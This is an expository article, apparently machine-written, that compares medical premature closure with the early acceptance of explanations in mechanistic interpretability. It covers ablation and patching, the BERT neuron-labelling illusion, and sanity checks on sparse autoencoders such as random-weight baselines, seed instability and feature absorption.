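# Premature Closure in Mechanistic Interpretability: How Explanations of Neural Networks Get Accepted Too Early

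## What premature closure is and how claims about a network's mechanism are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so nobody knows in advance what steps the finished network carries out. Researchers measure what its parts do, alter some of them, and propose a mechanistic explanation, which is a claim about which internal parts produce a behaviour and by what steps.

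Some of these explanations later turned out to be wrong, or to hold more narrowly than first thought. One way to make such an error is what medicine calls premature closure, the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis or, for a network, a first explanation. The term is not established in interpretability research, and it can also have a different meaning in writing about AI. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) uses it for language models that answer a medical question before they have enough information. Five models did this at rates between 20.7% and 44.6% on a set of health questions.

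Interpretability researchers have raised this worry under other names. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, and point to two papers that reached conflicting conclusions. Without such a system, they say, the people responsible for medical AI or autonomous vehicles and machines cannot certify that a finding is valid, and many findings go unused.

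### A clinical case

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and difficulty finding words. Scans showed masses in two regions of his brain, which suggested cancer or an infection. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and after consulting several specialists the doctors made vasculitis their provisional diagnosis. They gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and he improved and went home.

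Over the next month he continued to feel well, but repeated scans showed the lesions growing. The doctors kept to their diagnosis. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and with severe language problems, and a second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A review of the case notes found that the doctors had gradually come to write and think of the "provisional" diagnosis of vasculitis as certain, even as the scans contradicted it.

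Newman-Toker thinks it was reasonable to adopt vasculitis as a working diagnosis and start treatment, because it accounted for all the recent symptoms and carried a risk of stroke. The problem was how the team interpreted the patient's improvement. Steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including tumours with swelling around them, so he might well have felt better whichever diagnosis was correct.

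Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if vasculitis) ÷ P(result if tumour)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 3 to 1 for vasculitis over a tumour, and that 80% of vasculitis patients and 70% of tumour patients feel better on steroids. Improvement multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability of vasculitis from 75% to 77%. Suppose also that lesions keep growing in 20% of treated vasculitis patients and 90% of treated tumour patients. A scan showing growth then lowers the probability from 77% to 43%. A result, whether from a course of steroids or an experiment on a network, is evidence only to the extent that its probability differs between the rival explanations.

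Premature closure overlaps with anchoring and confirmation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to lock on to striking features of a case too early and then fail to adjust the first impression when later information arrives. Confirmation bias, as Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015) define it in *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’*, means using the information that supports an initial diagnosis while ignoring the information that does not. In the vasculitis case, holding on to the diagnosis through a month of worsening scans was anchoring. Giving the patient's good spirits more weight than those scans would be confirmation bias. Premature closure occurred when people stopped asking what else the lesions could be.

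Mull and colleagues treat premature closure as a result of the other biases. This makes it more practical than they are for judging research, because a reader can usually tell from a paper whether its authors tested a rival to their idea, but seldom whether they were anchored to it.

### How strong the medical evidence is

The best-known figures come from Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*. They gathered 100 diagnostic errors involving internists from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. For each case, the researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and listed what had contributed to the error.

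Seven cases involved no fault. In the other 93, the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, or 5.9 per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of cases and system factors, such as inefficient procedures or poor communication, to 65%, so a large share of cases had both. Premature closure was the most common cognitive cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

The collection contains only errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often doctors stop looking early and turn out to be right. They must do so many times a day, since nobody can pursue every alternative for every headache. The figures therefore show that early stopping is common among diagnoses that went wrong, but not how risky it is in general.

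A more damaging objection is that the reviewers knew from the start that each diagnosis was wrong. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of such knowledge by asking 37 physicians to read eight case histories and mark on a list which cognitive biases each one contained. Half the histories had endings that implied a correct diagnosis, and the other half had endings that implied an error. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also barely agreed on which biases were present, with agreement coefficients between 0.000 and 0.044.

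These were short written cases, whereas Graber and colleagues had records and sometimes interviews, so the result may not carry over in full. It still weakens the ranking of causes considerably, because a reviewer can attach the label "premature closure" to any diagnosis that failed. Anyone who looks back at an overturned explanation of a network runs the same risk, because the missing experiment is obvious once somebody has published it. A fairer test is to ask which alternatives were reasonable at the time and whether the researchers could have checked them.

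One study has tried to observe premature closure directly. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 written cases. Each case had three versions: one without a misleading detail, one with the detail at the beginning, and one with it at the end. In a case of liver cirrhosis, the misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer years before. The researchers scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1 and timed the students' reading. They reasoned that a misleading detail at the start should make students read the rest faster if they settle on a diagnosis early, but more slowly if the detail sets two diagnoses in competition.

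Average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning. Reading time fell from 0.490 to 0.436 seconds per word when the detail came first, but did not differ significantly from normal when the detail came last. Premature closure would produce this pattern, but Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could too, since students who read only to verify a first idea might also read faster. The researchers also told the students to work quickly and said that a first impression is often correct.

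Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, explains the same results differently. The students could not have known that the detail was misleading, so to them it was one more clinical fact. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the case would also raise the probability of the wrong disease, and nobody would call it biased. Norman accepts that such a program would give the same answer wherever the detail appeared. This hardly matters for accuracy, because the difference between the early and late versions was not statistically significant. The students' faster reading is harder to explain this way, so it remains the better evidence for premature closure.

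Researchers also disagree about why doctors stop too early. Al Essa and colleagues argue that the root cause is missing knowledge, because in their earlier work misleading details had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. This seems to contradict the 2005 study, which found that knowledge faults were uncommon, but the two may be partly compatible. A chart can show that a doctor never looked for a tumour without showing whether the doctor knew that steroids can make a tumour patient feel better. Doctors who seem to have failed to consider alternatives may often not have known about a particular alternative, or about the test that would expose it.

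### What trials of remedies found

Trial results are broadly consistent with this. Naming the right alternative helps a lot, while general advice to think again helps little or not at all.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 medical students diagnose simulated patients with breathlessness. Students who gave only a final diagnosis were right in 49% of cases. Those who also had to write down and rank their own alternatives were right in 53%, which is no clear improvement. Others received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, and they were right in 75% of cases when the list included the correct diagnosis and 43% when it did not. The list made students more confident even when it lacked the correct diagnosis and did not make them more accurate. On a scale from 10 to 100, average confidence was 59 without a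 list, 73 with a list that included the correct diagnosis and 68 with a list that did not.

Deliberate reflection, in which a doctor goes back to a case after an initial diagnosis, has a small effect on accuracy, if any. Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (*Think Twice*, 2020) tested 167 physicians on difficult cases and found that average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on the second look. Physicians told to search for contradictory evidence did not improve significantly more than the others, which gives little support to the common advice to try to prove oneself wrong. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, 2018) found no effect in medical students.

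Training against bias has done worse. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a mnemonic, SLOW, that prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Participants who used it solved an average of 2.8 out of ten cases, compared with 3.1 in the control group. About three quarters of the people recruited dropped out, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews liked it and felt it improved their thinking.

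*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 experiments with 2,732 participants and found that the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, after excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand. The effect is small but real, and the methods require few resources.

Newman-Toker suggests that doctors attach a degree of certainty, such as a percentage, to every diagnosis and carry it forward in the notes. In the vasculitis case, the treating team never fully learned of the pathologist's doubts, and its own doubts disappeared during follow-up. Writing "60%" in the notes might have preserved those doubts for longer. Newman-Toker offers no trial data for this proposal.

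### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. Interpretability researchers have studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, a great deal. It has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

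Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then the layer performs two additions:

x′ = x + the outputs of the layer's attention heads

x″ = x′ + the output of the layer's neurons

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

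An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it calculates a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and then copies in a mixture of information from those positions, in proportion to their weights. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the network should rate "are" as more likely than "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" when at "cabinet" can bring information about the keys to where the network must predict the verb. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

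A neuron works within a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple function that shrinks most negative values to nearly zero, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. The activation of any part is the number or vector it produces on a given input. Researchers also look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they claim stand for a concept, such as "plural". A feature can be spread over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many features.

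Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much each head or neuron adds directly to a given token's score. This calculation is incomplete, since the network rescales the stream before using it and a head may matter mainly through its effect on what later layers write.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that its discoverers claim carries out a task. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit or an explanation reproduces what the full network does. Even if only whole attention heads are considered, GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, about 2 × 10⁴³, and identifying a subset doesn't explain what each head in it does.

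### Probes, ablation and patching

Some methods only involve observing the network's activations. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. For example, a researcher might record the stream at "cabinet" for a thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. But the network may not use the information to choose the verb, so the probe's success is compatible with many mechanisms.

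Researchers interfere with a component to learn whether it matters. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution and measure how the output changes. Three replacements for the missing activation are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the value the component produces on some other input.

A toy example shows how they differ. The score is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", so a positive score favours "are". On "The keys to the cabinet", one attention head adds 3 to the score and the rest of the network adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. On "The key to the cabinet", the head adds −1 and the rest adds −0.5, for a total of −1.5. If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, the head's average contribution is 1. The following table shows the results of ablating the head on the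 plural sentence. The last column gives the probability of "are" when the only choice is between the two verbs.

| Treatment of the head | Its contribution | Score | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Resample ablation, value from "The key to the cabinet" | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The score drops by 3 under zero ablation, 2 under mean ablation and 4 under resample ablation, and only resample ablation makes the network switch to "is". All three figures are correct, but each compares the head with a different baseline. Zero ablation compares it with an output of zero, which the later layers may never have met in training and may respond to oddly. Mean ablation keeps whatever the head contributes on every input and removes only what varies. But the average can be artificial too. Here it is 1,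 which the head produces on neither sentence. Resample ablation always inserts a value that the network really produces, but that value then sits among activations from a different sentence, and the result depends on which other sentence the researcher picked. The choice of method can change how faithful a proposed circuit appears to be.

All three can also miss a part that matters. Suppose a second head normally adds nothing to the score but adds 2 whenever the first head outputs zero. Zero ablation of the first head then lowers the score by only 1, to 2.5, instead of by 3. Researchers call this self-repair. A small ablation effect may therefore mean that a component is unimportant or that another component has compensated for its loss.

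Activation patching, which some researchers call an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Resample ablation is one use of it. Researchers often run it in the opposite direction. They run the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and store every activation. Then they run it on "The key to the cabinet", but at one chosen head they insert the stored value from the plural sentence. In the toy network the head now contributes 3 and the rest still contributes −0.5, so the score rises from −1.5 to 2.5. A common summary is the share of the gap between the two sentences that the patch closes:

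(2.5 − (−1.5)) ÷ (3.5 − (−1.5)) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Putting the singular value into the plural run tests whether the head's normal value is needed there. Putting the plural value into the singular run tests whether that change alone is enough to shift the answer. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads can produce the answer alone. Disabling one head then changes little, but inserting the plural value at one of them can change the answer completely. A researcher who ran only the disabling test might wrongly rule out both heads.

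A figure of 0.8 is strong evidence that this head carries most of what distinguishes the two sentences, but much weaker evidence about what the head computes. The head might track whether the grammatical subject is plural, track whether the first noun is plural (subject or not), or respond to a final "s". All three mechanisms predict the same patching result on this pair of sentences, so by Bayes' rule the result doesn't change their relative odds, no matter how large the effect is or how many times someone repeats the test.

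Other sentences would distinguish these explanations. In "Near the keys, the cabinet", the first noun is plural but the subject is singular. In "The children near the cabinet", the subject is plural but does not end in "s". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about gender in machine translation. One interpretation of a model's internals is that the model uses a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, and another is that it uses gender directly. Both interpretations are reproducible, so only testing their differing predictions on unfamiliar kinds of data can show which one justifies an intervention on the model.

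### From diagnosis to mechanism

The steps of a diagnosis carry over fairly directly to interpretability. The symptom is the behaviour to be explained, here the choice of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The candidate causes are the mechanisms that could produce it, and the tests are probes, ablations and patches. Researchers accept a mechanism when they present it as the way the network does the task, and others accept it, with larger consequences, when they build on it without retesting it.

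A successful patch is much like the patient's response to steroids. In both cases, an intervention has the visible effect that the working explanation predicted, and it is tempting to treat this as confirmation without asking what the alternatives would have predicted. Certainty can also grow when later papers present a mechanism as established fact, although its discoverers called it a hypothesis.

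In the checklist trial, students did better when the checklist included the right answer, which suggests that the difficulty lies in thinking of that answer unaided. Doctors can consult a list of the causes of breathlessness because earlier doctors compiled one. Interpretability has no comparable list of the ways a transformer might make a verb agree with its subject, so a researcher who proposes one explanation usually has to think of the alternatives too.

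Interpretability researchers can test explanations more easily than doctors can. They can run a network repeatedly on the same input and change a single activation while holding everything else fixed. A doctor cannot rerun a patient's month at home without the steroids, or remove the swelling and leave the tumour in place. Once a researcher has thought of a rival explanation, testing it may take an afternoon of computing. Researchers should therefore be held to a stricter standard than doctors for what counts as premature closure, at least when they have access to the network's weights.

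In another respect the researcher is worse off than the physician, because there is usually no equivalent of an autopsy. A second biopsy settled the vasculitis case, and autopsies revealed some of the errors that Graber and colleagues collected. Both gave answers that did not depend on the original reasoning. A researcher can already see every weight and activation in a network, but usually has no such independent way to check a description of what they do together. Two descriptions may fit all the available evidence equally well, and the question of whether the evidence singles out one of them is the problem of identifiability. When a new account of a network replaces an old one, it has generally survived more tests, but a further test may overturn it too. The main exceptions are networks that researchers construct or train so that they know the mechanism beforehand, which lets them check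 an interpretability method against a known answer.

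## Neurons and features named from their strongest examples

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often run a large text collection through the network, record the neuron's activation on each sentence, and read the ten or twenty sentences with the highest values. If nearly all of these sentences concern legal contracts, the researchers call it a "legal contracts" neuron. The method works on any component, requires no theory of the network, and gives readers a label they can check quickly, but it also makes it easy to accept that label too early.

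The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a small part of the evidence about what it does. Suppose a neuron is active on 50,000 sentences. The top twenty are 0.04% of those sentences, and the other 49,980 may concern something else. The top examples also don't show where the neuron is inactive. Contracts that fail to activate a "legal contracts" neuron are evidence against the label, but a researcher who reads only the top examples won't see them.

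Selection makes this worse, because a network has thousands of neurons and a paper has room for perhaps a dozen. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes earlier work by Mu and Andreas, who observed all the neurons and then chose the meaningful ones by their responses. This is a sensible way to find interesting neurons, but it provides little evidence about the typical neuron. If 5% of 3,000 neurons had top examples that shared a theme by chance, researchers would have 150 persuasive cases to choose from.

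### One BERT neuron with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and treated each position in the vector as a neuron.

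The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each dataset. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering data, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who had only the Quora data would have given the neuron a clear label that didn't fit the other two datasets.

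To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted whether each set had a pattern, such as a topic, a phrase or a structural property like length. Two people read each set. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some contained the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), and the rest contained ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

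| Ten sentences chosen as | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

A neuron's top sentences share a pattern far more often than random sentences do. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and there is no reason to think that BERT represents a concept with an arbitrary mixture of neurons. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron encodes that concept. The patterns also changed with the data, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

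Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, the geometry of BERT's vectors and the annotators. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector alone. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the top ten often share a topic simply because they are near one another, and the topic need not become more common along the direction as a whole. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with oneereporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

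Unusual sentences also skewed the rankings, with the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest accounting for 48% of all top activations. The illusion persisted when the researchers left those questions out, so they don't fully explain it.

They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They divided each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from group to group. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce, so most of the apparent concepts were specific to a dataset rather than general to BERT.

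The rival explanation, that the pattern came from the dataset, was reasonable from the start, and testing it required only a second set of sentences. In pilot work with one dataset, the researchers had found seemingly clear meanings for many neurons. They narrowly avoided premature closure by testing a second dataset before publishing any labels.

Later researchers have partly adopted the remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports that the top examples for each neuron studied came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, varied text dataset. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur, and leaves the neurons' behaviour below their maximum activation range to future work.

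### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

One response to such results is that single neurons are the wrong thing to label. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, the directions that represent them must overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions from the activations.

An SAE has two parts. Its encoder reads an activation vector x and computes an activation z for each feature in a large dictionary. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions d, each multiplied by its activation, together with a fixed vector b:

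x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

No z can be negative, and most are zero. In the classic design, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with vectors of 2,304 numbers, might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time.

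This objective does not reward a feature for having a meaning or for matching a step in the network's computation. Researchers hope that a dictionary that can rebuild activations from a few features will contain the features the network uses.

Nobody can read examples for 73,728 features, so researchers have language models write the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that others have since adopted. One model receives 40 short texts that activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts. In detection scoring, it predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature.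 Fuzzing scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.69).

Descriptions written from the top examples were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers who use top examples both to write a label and to score it will not notice when it fails on weaker activations.

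Some published labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature that Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, described as responding to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses features labelled "monetary values and financial information" and "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques". The strongest activations listed for these features occurred only on the marker that opens every text. The same study found features that were active on over 90% of tokens. These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how common bad labels are.

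A high score is evidence that a label predicts when a feature is active. To judge whether it is also evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned, we need to know how often features score highly when the network has learned nothing.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights. One version had the model's initial weights, from before training. For two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embedding table, which turns each token into a vector.

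As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word never entered the network in the same form twice.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features and scored their descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The SAEs fell into broadly the same groups when measured by how well they reconstructed the activations.

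A possible reason is that the control network, despite its random weights, still receives the same vector every time the word "river" appears, and its layers pass on a scrambled but consistent trace of that vector. An SAE can assign a feature to the trace, and "the word *river*" is then an accurate label that is easy to score. Heap and colleagues propose that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers either preserve or strengthen. They show with toy models that both are possible but do not settle which explains their results.

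Token entropy, a measure of how many different tokens activate a feature, did separate trained networks from random ones. It is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in trained networks, but in random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

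The SAEs on trained networks had therefore found features that went beyond single words, and the usual scores had not reflected the difference. But entropy can't replace those scores, because it was also consistently high in the control, where the features had no consistent meaning.

Researchers had considered the random-weight explanation before. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that their description scores differed. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap was clearest in the smallest Pythia models and narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. This early evidence was sound for the networks tested, but researchers were wrong to trust high scores in much larger language models without repeating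 the comparison, which requires only training another SAE on a randomised copy of the model.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

A related test keeps the trained network and handicaps the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from February 2026, compared normal SAEs with three restricted variants:

- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and never change. The encoder can still learn when to activate each one.
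- With a frozen encoder, random vectors determine which inputs each feature responds to. Training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The table shows results for one common SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active at a time. Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without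 altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, a language model described 200 random features from each SAE, using up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Another model then used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature, when half of them did. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. If the sample was representative, that would be roughly 22,000 of the SAE's 73,728 features.

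This repeats the BERT result on a larger scale. A random direction through real activations often picks out texts with something in common, because the activations are structured. The frozen variants had features with labels as natural as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A paper that showed only the best dozen features of a frozen SAE could look much like one reporting a real discovery.

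Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The best baseline for each measure comes close, but no single baseline does so on all of them. They also compared the variants statistically, using two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama, with three runs of each. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. A fairer summary is that baselines with random parts score well enough that a high score means little on its own.

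The strongest baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, is also only partly random. A soft-frozen direction can consist of 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that the network uses. It still has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and it satisfies the constraint. Its similarity to the direction the network uses is 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal, so its high scores don't show that an SAE can succeed without learning. The fully frozen variants test that better, and their scores are mostly lower.

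The study's most direct evidence comes from artificial activations. The researchers built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those were the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations quite well from a mostly wrong dictionary. The known directions were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic, but the researchers expect real correlations to make the task harder. They say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting the method.

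### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE lists the features a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other to maximize overall similarity. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

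By this standard, two SAEs trained on a small Pythia model, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Unshared features had lower description scores on average, but some had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a second training run would find the same feature.

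This is an identifiability problem, because the activations don't determine a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the other 95. The average was about 75%, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures because this study used a different network and different SAEs, and matched features by decoder direction alone.

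Removing some of the stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, damaged both the reconstruction and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

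As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space across SAEs. Suppose a network's activations vary across a flat plane. One SAE might represent positions on it using north and east, and another using north-east and south-east. Both pairs describe the plane correctly and neither is special, so a label for "north-east" would name an arbitrary direction that one SAE happened to learn. This kind of seed dependence undermines the naming of individual features more than the use of SAEs to summarize activations.

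The usual measures don't track whether a feature is stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features in one SAE design closely matched those in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Description scores did not rise consistently with more data, and in several cases were higher with less.

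### Features that miss cases their labels cover

A feature that appears with every seed can still have a misleading label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, was 0.81. Yet it did not activate on "short", which the network can spell.

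A different feature, 1085, responded to variants of "short". When the researchers ablated it on that word, the network's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they ablated any other feature. The effect disappeared when they repeated the ablation after removing the part of feature 1085 that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, which they had located with a probe. Feature 1085 was therefore carrying the first-letter information that feature 6510 should have carried, which the researchers call feature absorption.

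The SAE objective encourages a "starts with S" feature to stay inactive on some words that start with S. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a separate feature for each would activate both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A single feature pointing halfway between them, with an activation of √2, would reconstruct the vector equally well for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature can then stay inactive on "short", which lowers the loss but makes the feature harder to describe, because it no longer activates on every word that starts with S.

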